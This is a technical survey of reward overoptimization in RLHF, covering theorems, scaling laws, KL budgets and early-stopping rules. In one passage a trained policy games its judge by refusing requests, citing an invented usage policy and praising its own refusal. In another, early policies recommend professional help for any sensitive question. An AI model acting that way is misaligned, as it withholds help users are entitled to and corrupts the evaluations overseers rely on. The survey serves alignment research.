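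The large number depends on assuming that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning the reward for one outcome gives no information about the others. But reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the bound to a world where rewards are constant within known clusters of outcomes and independent between them. They argue that $p$ can stay very small there too. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which catastrophic proxies exist for a wide class of alignment tests, with the caveat that their existence doesn't make them likely.

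Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which concerns an objective of the same form as RLHF's. The agent maximizes $\lambda$ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a baseline, so $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. However little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than the baseline, provided that the policies making up the baseline aren't all equally good. The theorem doesn't identify that $\lambda$, and the proxy needn't be the one a developer has trained. The paper describes staying near a base policy and stopping early as techniques already in use, so it explains them after the fact.

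### The citations, graded

Gao et al. and Marklund et al. cite earlier results from this group, as do two other papers. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents detectors for agents in games and simulated robotics. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Every citation gets a 1 on the four-grade scale, where 1 is a mention and 4 is use in a released model.

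| Citing paper | Result cited | What the citation is for | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Unhackability | A list of theoretical models | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Omitted attributes | A resemblance to the measured decline | 1 |
| Shihab and colleagues | Unhackability | The definition, and an example of purely theoretical work | 1 |
| Marklund and colleagues | Unhackability | The definition of reward hacking | 1 |
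| Marklund and colleagues | Omitted attributes | A list of works on limiting optimization | 1 |
| Aouad and colleagues | Unhackability | Background, as a "very restrictive condition" | 1 |
| Aouad and colleagues | Large outcome spaces | Possible catastrophe, and a similar model | 1 |

Gao and colleagues knew both older results but still set the KL penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that tested it. They did so because the penalty had widened the gap between proxy and gold scores in their own experiment.

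Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats. They derive this from their own theorem, in a model close to the one Marklund and colleagues use, without using the unhackability theorem.

Other papers cite practice and experiments to explain the danger of strong optimization or the KL penalty. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Gao and colleagues and two other papers on learned rewards for the harm that strong optimization does. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives preventing reward hacking as one purpose of the penalty, citing Ziegler and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues, and one later paper. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits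 Stiennon and colleagues. The first two papers prove theorems of their own, so a lack of interest in theory probably doesn't explain their choice of citations.

All seven are research papers, so it remains unclear whether any developer has applied these results to a released model. Theory has also drawn on RLHF practice in at least one place, where Skalse and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues when observing that reward hacking "has usually been avoidable in practice" if developers take some care.

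### What a designer can take from the theorem

Under the theorem, an imperfect proxy offers no guarantee when optimization is unrestricted, so designers need to limit the optimization or repair the proxy. They can't use the theorem to choose a value of beta, a stopping time or the number of reward models in an ensemble, because hackability is a yes-or-no property that doesn't depend on how large the proxy's errors are or how much data went into it.

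Results that do give numbers need assumptions about those quantities. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves a guarantee on the trained policy's performance with beta set to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so beta would be 0.01 with 10,000 comparisons. Skalse also co-wrote a 2023 paper that derives a stopping rule, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, but neither paper's safeguard relies on the unhackability theorem.

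The theorem also gives no reason to prefer limiting optimization to repairing the proxy, or the reverse. It does not predict the results of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which compares the two. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate was 40.2 percent with KL regularization and 7.2 percent without it. With a reward model trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses, the policy did better without the regularization.

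One reply is that ruling out perfect proxies is itself useful design advice. On that basis, Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the optimization, treating a learned reward as a way to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deployment. They also suggest alternatives to reward maximization, including Taylor's quantilizers. This advice is sound and could stop a team from assuming that a reward model with excellent ranking accuracy is safe to optimize without limit.

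The advice came late for RLHF, though, because Stiennon and colleagues had already run their overoptimization experiment in 2020, with people judging the results. A team that wants to relax its limits because its reward model has improved would learn more from repeating that experiment than from the theorem, which applies equally to a slightly flawed reward model and a terrible one.

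## Optimization budgets and the reward model scaling laws

Setting an optimization budget means choosing a number, and the overoptimization experiment that Stiennon and colleagues ran in 2020 showed one way to find it. But each point on a curve like theirs requires many human comparisons, and a developer who changes the reward model has to measure the curve again. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which let them trace many curves and fit formulas to them.

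### The gold reward model

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model, treating its score as the truth. They generated pairs of responses and labeled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score along the way.

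One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one ranked highest by a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-ranked of 100 was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. The highest-ranked of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for single questions jump around like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

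Larger proxy reward models reached higher peak gold scores. More data also raised the peak, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons didn't change it.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. (KL behaves like a squared distance, and Anthropic researchers had already plotted reward against its square root.) The two fitted curves for the gold score are

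$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values in the two formulas. This $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the beta that weights a KL penalty.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

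(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2\alpha/\beta - 2}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

For best-of-n with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 6.25$ gives $n \approx 1{,}400$.

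| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Drawing 100 samples instead of 1,400 would lower the gold score by about 6 percent and cut sampling by 93 percent. In this example, the compute needed for sampling would probably limit n long before overoptimization did.

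The reinforcement learning peak is harder to locate, because its position depends exponentially on the ratio of the coefficients. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at 20 nats. If the true $\beta$ is 10 percent higher, the peak is at 13 nats. But a developer who kept the 20-nat budget would still get about 97 percent of the best score, so even a rather bad estimate of the budget lowers the score only slightly on this curve.

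### Formulas chosen by fit

Gao and colleagues say they chose both formulas by experimenting with their data. Neither came from a theory of Goodhart's law. The best-of-n formula has better evidence because it predicted results they had not yet seen. They proposed it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it held up well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

The reinforcement learning formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, which can't be right, but the paper keeps it because the alternatives were worse. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ gives a sensible slope but extrapolates much less accurately. A power law needs a third coefficient, and that coefficient was small in the best fits, which makes the power law nearly a logarithm.

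The coefficients vary smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changes, and the improvement from larger reward models comes from a falling $\beta$. This is the most useful result for planning a budget, because it allows forecasts for reward models that have not been trained yet. The coefficients vary much less regularly with the amount of data.

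Gao and colleagues first turn to theory in the discussion, after the results, where they sort their findings by the four kinds of Goodhart failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

- *Regressional*: the proxy differs from the goal, so selecting on the proxy also selects for the difference. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
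- *Extremal*: the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values.
- *Causal*: proxy and goal are correlated, but the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so raising it may do nothing.
- *Adversarial*: someone games the proxy.

Gao and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting regressional Goodhart. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, and they interpret the gap between its slope and $\alpha$ as the share of optimization that goes into noise. They expect extremal Goodhart to be mostly responsible for $\beta$, and so for the decline in the true score. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They expect causal failures to look like regressional ones, and think their models are too weak to produce adversarial ones.

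This is a plausible reading, but no experiment in the paper separates the four kinds. The split between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is also partly arbitrary in the reinforcement learning formula, where changing the unit of KL from nats to bits moves some of one term into the other. The authors applied the categories to a result they already had, so the categories are a later explanation and didn't determine the form of either curve.

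### A nat of best-of-n and a nat of PPO

Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reach overoptimization. Best-of-n always samples from the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the previous update's policy, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

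KL also counts every change to the policy, whether or not the change affects the reward. Changes irrelevant to the reward can add up to a large KL, while a targeted change can alter the policy's behavior substantially with little KL. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. In the examples above, the best-of-n peak was at 6.25 nats and the reinforcement learning peak was at 20. A developer who applied the 20-nat budget to best-of-n would need to draw about 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

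*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of candidates. For any given expected proxy reward, the variant's KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. If selection is that close to the minimum, much of PPO's KL probably doesn't increase the reward.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n formula for KL, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is an upper bound. Earlier papers had used it as an equality. With two equally likely responses, the true KL can never exceed about 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to repeat a response. Its error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the likeliest response. At n = 1,400, keeping that bound below 0.1 nats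 requires that no response be likelier than about 1 in 40 million. Long answers meet this condition easily, but a short one such as "A sponge" may not. The error is on the cautious side, since the policy has drifted less than the formula suggests.

Budgets might still carry over between policies of different sizes under the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. That comparison covered only two sizes, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found a less consistent pattern in Pythia models trained with an objective that rewards entropy and has no reference policy. KL values that did no immediate harm at 1 and 6.9 billion parameters were associated with severe overoptimization at 2.8 billion. The training objectives differ, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it isn't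 safe to assume that a budget measured on a small policy holds for a large one.

### What the KL penalty added

All of these runs had the KL penalty switched off. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied its weight, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A run with a strong penalty might settle at some KL divergence, and a run without one would have the same gold score when it passed through that divergence. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised only the proxy score.

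Gao et al. compare the effect of the KL penalty to early stopping. If that holds generally, a penalty weight, a stopping time and a KL budget all set the same quantity and differ only in convenience. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which slows the drift from the initial one. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they say they don't know why.

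Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the KL penalty again with language models as judges. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on one 8-billion-parameter policy, with one 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first. Reward hacking appeared at every weight. They call this consistent with the 2022 finding, though they tested whether any penalty would prevent the decline in gold score, which is a coarser question than whether a penalty improves the gold score at equal KL.

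Another of their results is more troubling for the whole method. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising, but the outputs showed that the policy had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy that forbade exactly that request, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold judge scored these responses highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. A developer who set a budget from that gold curve would conclude that no limit was needed. Gao and colleagues had warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could exploit a proxy adversarially, and an 8-billion-parameter model was enough to do something very similar.

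### Splitting the budget into rounds

Collecting fresh labels during training was already a common practice when the scaling laws appeared. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate its benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

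Using $k$ rounds instead of one adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4.48$, going from one round to three raises the score from 1.79 to 3.76. The loss that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes to regressional Goodhart remains, because $\alpha$ doesn't change.

Taken literally, the formula implies that the best total distance and the best score both grow in proportion to the number of rounds, without limit. Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some number of rounds, which they don't identify. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran the experiment with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. The most robust variant restarted each round from the base policy, so its distances didn't add up across rounds as the formula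 assumes. The formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but a developer couldn't have used it to decide when to stop collecting labels.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the exact solution of the penalized objective, which expresses the reward as beta times $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. The constant cancels in comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can substitute this expression into the reward model's loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The resulting loss still contains beta.

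*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these algorithms on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models of three sizes and seven values of beta. For all three algorithms, win rates as judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the KL grew. With the loosest KL budgets, the models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once. This result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about policy size, because in these algorithms one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model.

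The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Data of this kind can confirm that win rates rise and then fall without settling which equation describes the curve.

Their theoretical argument is that the comparisons don't determine how much probability a policy gives to responses that were never compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy considers equally likely. The data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and it is lowest when the two probabilities are equal. A policy that gives A and B 50 percent each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 5 percent each and puts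 90 percent on C, which nobody has rated. Real datasets leave almost every possible response uncompared. In a small simulation with a single preference, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

That account convincingly explains how a decline can happen and why beta doesn't prevent it, but it doesn't give the KL divergence at which the decline should begin. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, within any one model size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons hardly predicted the quality of the policy, so a developer can't use that accuracy to set the optimization budget either.

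### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad and colleagues published a theorem in September 2026 that does address the size of the budget. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The expected gain in true reward over the base policy is then at most

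$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines a limit from KL alone with a limit from the data. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by $m$, with its spread fixed, requires $m^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so $K$ nats allow a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues say that their bounds explain the square-root growth Gao and colleagues measured at small KL divergences, although the model assumes normally distributed rewards. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The best of $N$ normal draws is no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and the data contain no information about any other response.

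Using more KL than the data can support achieves nothing, so they advise a KL budget that grows like $\log(pM)$. With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the budget is $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats. With a million comparisons, it rises to 9.2 nats, and the ceiling on the gain rises by 14 percent, from 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations. For best-of-n, the extra 2.3 nats require roughly ten times as many samples.

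The theorem is incomplete as a recipe because it indicates how fast the budget should grow but leaves its starting level open. That level depends on $p$, a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, which a developer cannot measure directly. A tenfold error in guessing $p$ shifts the budget by 2.3 nats, as much as a tenfold change in the data.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest gold score over a range of budgets. These peaks grew with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, that fit explained 99.2 percent of the variance and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, too small a difference to choose between them, but the square root fit the larger proxies better. The results support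 the budget rule only indirectly, because the fits concern the height of the peak and the rule concerns its location. The researchers also applied best-of-n and an idealized reweighting to stored responses, and didn't train any policy.

### Leveling off and declining

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The 2026 theorem establishes the weak form, but a bound that levels off doesn't by itself explain the decline in the 2022 curves, which show the strong form.

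The strong form can't occur with the proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct. That proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward. A larger budget never lowers the best attainable proxy reward, so it never lowers the true reward either. Their warning that a budget growing too fast risks overoptimization holds only under some further assumption about the proxy.

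One such assumption is that the reward model gives some unfamiliar responses very high scores at random. Unfamiliar responses are only average in this setup, so a policy with a large budget would replace good responses with average ones, and its gain would fall back toward zero. Trained reward models plausibly err in this way, which is the extremal failure again. But the decline would then come from the errors of a particular reward model, so the number of comparisons alone wouldn't determine where it starts.

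### Budgets in released models

A limited search found no released model whose developers took a KL budget or a value of n from any of these laws, though this is only weak evidence against influence. The closest case is Llama 2, which Meta fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs, as Beirami and colleagues note. This doesn't show that Meta used a scaling law to choose n, and OpenAI researchers had used best-of-n since 2020. KL targets date back even further, to the adaptive controller of 2019. The data-dependent rule appeared only in September 2026, too late to have influenced most models now in use.

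The 2022 work has had a clearer effect on how researchers run experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested its safeguard in the same synthetic setup, and Liu and colleagues took their design from it. They also trained without a KL penalty by default because, they say, it hadn't helped in their own runs. They cite the earlier result, which is a measurement rather than a theorem, only as agreeing with theirs.

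Developers may have a practical reason not to use the formulas. Fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a reward model requires trustworthy scores at several KL divergences, and a team that has those scores can usually see where they peak without the formulas. The formulas save work only when a team extrapolates to a reward model or a divergence that it hasn't tried, and in that case it would be relying on coefficients from a synthetic setup in which the gold model's judgments are correct by definition.

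## Early stopping, the theorem and the practice

A developer who can measure the true reward during training can stop when it peaks. Stopping in time is harder without that measurement. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for doing so. Developers were already stopping runs early by then, so the theorem can't explain why they started, but it could still have changed how they choose when to stop.

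### Training as a path through a polytope

The rule applies to tasks with a finite number of states and actions. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its visit counts, as Skalse and colleagues did for the unhackability theorem. The counts form a vector $\eta$ with one entry for each action in each state, so every policy is a point. The points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomize. With two states and two actions, each point has four coordinates, but the constraints of the task confine the points to a two-dimensional figure with at most four corners.

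Expected reward is linear in the visit counts, so a reward function can be treated as a vector in this space that points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Any part of the vector perpendicular to the space that the policies occupy doesn't affect how policies rank, so Karwowski and colleagues remove it by projection.

The angle $\theta$ between the projected proxy and the projected true reward measures how much the proxy differs from the true reward. At zero degrees the two rank all policies identically, while at 90 degrees moving straight in the proxy's direction leaves the true reward unchanged.

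Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it can move exactly in the proxy's direction, and if $\theta$ is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the probability of some action falls to zero, so the path hits a face and has to bend to run along it. Each bend turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and the true reward may start to fall after any of them.

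This account attributes the decline to the limits on what a policy can do. The proxy is equally wrong everywhere, since $\theta$ never changes, whereas in the extremal account it becomes less accurate in unfamiliar territory.

### The stopping rule

Let $\hat J$ be the expected proxy reward, $\hat R$ the proxy as a vector and $M$ the projection. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

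$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1}) - \hat J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\|} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\|M\hat R\|.$$

The left side is the slope of the next segment, meaning the proxy gain per unit of movement. The theorem behind the rule is that this inequality holds exactly when some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy ranks the current policy above the next one. Until then, every step improves the policy under every candidate for the true reward. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake, since training would then end before its first step.)

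For example, let $\theta$ be 30 degrees and the norm $\|M\hat R\|$ be 1, so the threshold is 0.5. Three successive segments have slopes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Segment | Proxy gain per unit | Angle to the proxy | True gain per unit, worst case | True gain per unit, best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 26° | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 53° | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 66° | −0.11 | 0.80 |

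Training stops before the third segment because the true reward could fall along it. The slope divided by the norm is the cosine of the angle between the segment and the proxy, which is 66 degrees for the third segment. The true reward may lie up to 30 degrees further away, so its angle to the segment could be as large as 96 degrees, and the true reward falls when that angle exceeds 90.

The last column shows how much reward this caution can lose. If the true reward lay on the favorable side, the third segment would have gained 0.80 per unit. The rule ends training if even one candidate is unfavorable, however unlikely that candidate is.

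The stopping point in this example is the same for any $\theta$ between about 24 and 37 degrees. At 40 degrees training would stop after one segment, and at 20 degrees it would continue through all three. Setting $\theta$ too high only gives up some reward, but setting it too low removes the guarantee, and the decline can then be as bad as with no stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that slopes never increase along a path of steepest ascent, so the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward on that path. An algorithm whose slopes sometimes increase might stop too soon, but it would still avoid a decline in true reward.

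They also derive a penalty that finds the policy with the best worst-case performance anywhere in the polytope. The penalty is proportional to the length of the component of $\eta$ perpendicular to the proxy, and its coefficient is $\tan(\theta)$ times the proxy's norm. The theory determines this coefficient only if $\theta$ is given.

### What the rule cost in small environments

The experiments used small tabular tasks, in which a computer can list every state: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff edge, randomly generated tasks with up to 512 states, and trees. For each task, the researchers randomly drew a true reward and a second reward, then blended them in different proportions to make 10 proxies. In 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased.

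With the stopping rule, the true reward never fell. The implementation failed numerically in 320 cases, about 1 percent. The result on true reward confirms the theorem more than it tests the rule's usefulness, because the researchers knew both the true and proxy rewards and could calculate $\theta$ exactly.

The loss of reward is the more informative result. On average, stopping early lost about 10 percent of the true reward in the random tasks, 20 percent in the trees, 30 percent in the ordinary grids and 44 percent in the cliff grids. The median loss in the random tasks was close to zero, and in some runs stopping early gained reward. But four fifths of the data points showed no decline in true reward, and the rule often stopped those runs too. Karwowski and colleagues call the size of the loss somewhat surprising and recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. Most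 developers of chat models would not say that applies to them.

### Why nobody seems to use it on language models

A brief literature search found no work that applies the rule, or an approximation of it, to a language model. Some papers on reward hacking in language models cite Karwowski and colleagues, but a citation alone is the weakest of the four grades of influence. These papers include *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

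The closest thing to a principled stopping rule for RLHF uses a detector of reward hacking called MOP. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the detector and uses it to decide when to stop training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 judged the results substantially better than those from an ordinary reward model, and also better than those from the same reward model with a KL penalty. MOP detects signs that hacking has begun, whereas Karwowski and colleagues' rule stops training before any candidate true reward could fall.

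One obstacle to using their rule is that it requires the visit counts. In RLHF these are response probabilities, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different 100-token responses. Karwowski and colleagues reply that a developer could estimate the counts by sampling from the policy, though this may be expensive and noisy, or by approximately solving a system of linear equations.

Sampling might be good enough to estimate the distance between two policies, since a language model provides the probability of each response it generates. The threshold is a worse problem, because $\|M\hat R\|$ weights every possible response equally, including gibberish.

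Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses whose proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the norm is 1,000. The model starts with its probability spread evenly over 100 sensible responses, and training moves a probability of $m$ from these to responses that score 3 points higher. This raises the expected proxy score by $3m$. Taking $m$ away from 100 responses moves the policy by at least $m/10$, so the slope can't exceed 30. The rule would allow no training unless $\theta$ were below 1.7 degrees.

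The tabular experiments don't have this problem, because their policies start by choosing actions uniformly at random. A fine-tuned language model starts very close to the polytope's boundary because it already gives almost every string of tokens a negligible probability. A distance that weighted responses by their probability under the reference policy might work better, but it would need its own theorem.

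The second obstacle is that nobody knows $\theta$ for a reward model. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly from expensive expert evaluations of the true reward. Either method could give a plausible estimate, but the guarantee needs an upper bound. $\theta$ depends on how the reward model scores strange responses as well as ordinary ones, and expert judgments of ordinary responses provide little information about the strange ones. As with the scaling-law formulas, a team that can afford expert evaluations during training has little need for the rule.

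### Held-out reward models at Anthropic

The best-documented early practice is Anthropic's. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Yuntao Bai, Andy Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to know when a policy had begun to exploit its reward model. They wrote that the rigorous method is to have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. Because that is slow and expensive, they also trained a separate reward model on each half of their comparison data. They trained policies against one, the "train" model, and scored them with the other, the "test" model.

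The scores from the training and test reward models agreed early in training and then diverged, with the test model scoring lower. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues compare the method to the train and test sets of supervised learning, so its documented source is ordinary machine learning practice. They use it as a diagnostic and don't derive a stopping rule from the divergence.

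They also point out its main weakness, which is that the two reward models may share errors. If labelers consistently overrate confident answers, both models learn to overrate them, and their scores can still agree as the answers get worse.

Human comparisons were not simple to interpret either. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy, they found much less improvement than the reward model had predicted. But a significant part of the gap came from differences between the crowdworkers' conversations and the prompts used to score the policy in training. A developer who treated the whole gap as overoptimization would have stopped training too soon.

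Some of Anthropic's runs did end early, but this was because they had become unstable. Bai and colleagues trained larger models for longer because those models' training was more robust.

One of their failures shows the limits of any single stopping time. Some earlier policies answered every remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. Stopping sooner would have reduced the first problem but worsened the second. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

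Anthropic's researchers also retrained the reward model on new comparisons of their best policy's responses, then trained a new policy against it. They arrived at this loop by noticing that their reward models lacked data at high scores. Karwowski and colleagues later proposed an idealized version, in which a developer gets better information about the true reward whenever the early-stopping rule would halt training.

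A KL threshold or penalty would be a simpler way to decide when to stop, but Bai and colleagues hardly limited KL. Their penalty coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 points off the score. A 0.1-point difference changes the predicted chance of being preferred from 50 to 52.5 percent. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

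### Choosing a checkpoint for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI documents its open models in unusual detail. Its *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two training stages in which developers had to decide when to stop, for different reasons in each.

For preference tuning, the developers used DPO, making one pass through the data and varying the learning rate and the number of comparisons. With a single pass, using fewer comparisons amounts to stopping sooner. They justify early stopping in the released model with their own experiments on different data mixtures, reporting that it "is important for performant preference tuning". They chose among the resulting checkpoints with a suite of benchmarks, then read outputs from each as an informal "vibe-test".

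Reinforcement learning came next, using mostly verifiable rewards. The developers first released the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. They stopped because they had run out of compute, and they note that performance was still improving.

| Benchmark | After preference tuning | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
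| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a language model) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Of these checkpoints, the one from before reinforcement learning scores best on the chat benchmark, while the last one scores best on the other three. The final 5-point drop in chat is well outside the benchmark's usual variation between runs, a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Whether the drop is overoptimization depends on how far one trusts AlpacaEval, which is itself a proxy that developers have often gamed. Lambert says in his course that Olmo 3's developers released the checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores instead of others that did best on chat benchmarks of this kind. They had to judge which measure mattered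 more, and the stopping rule can't help with that because it assumes a single true reward.

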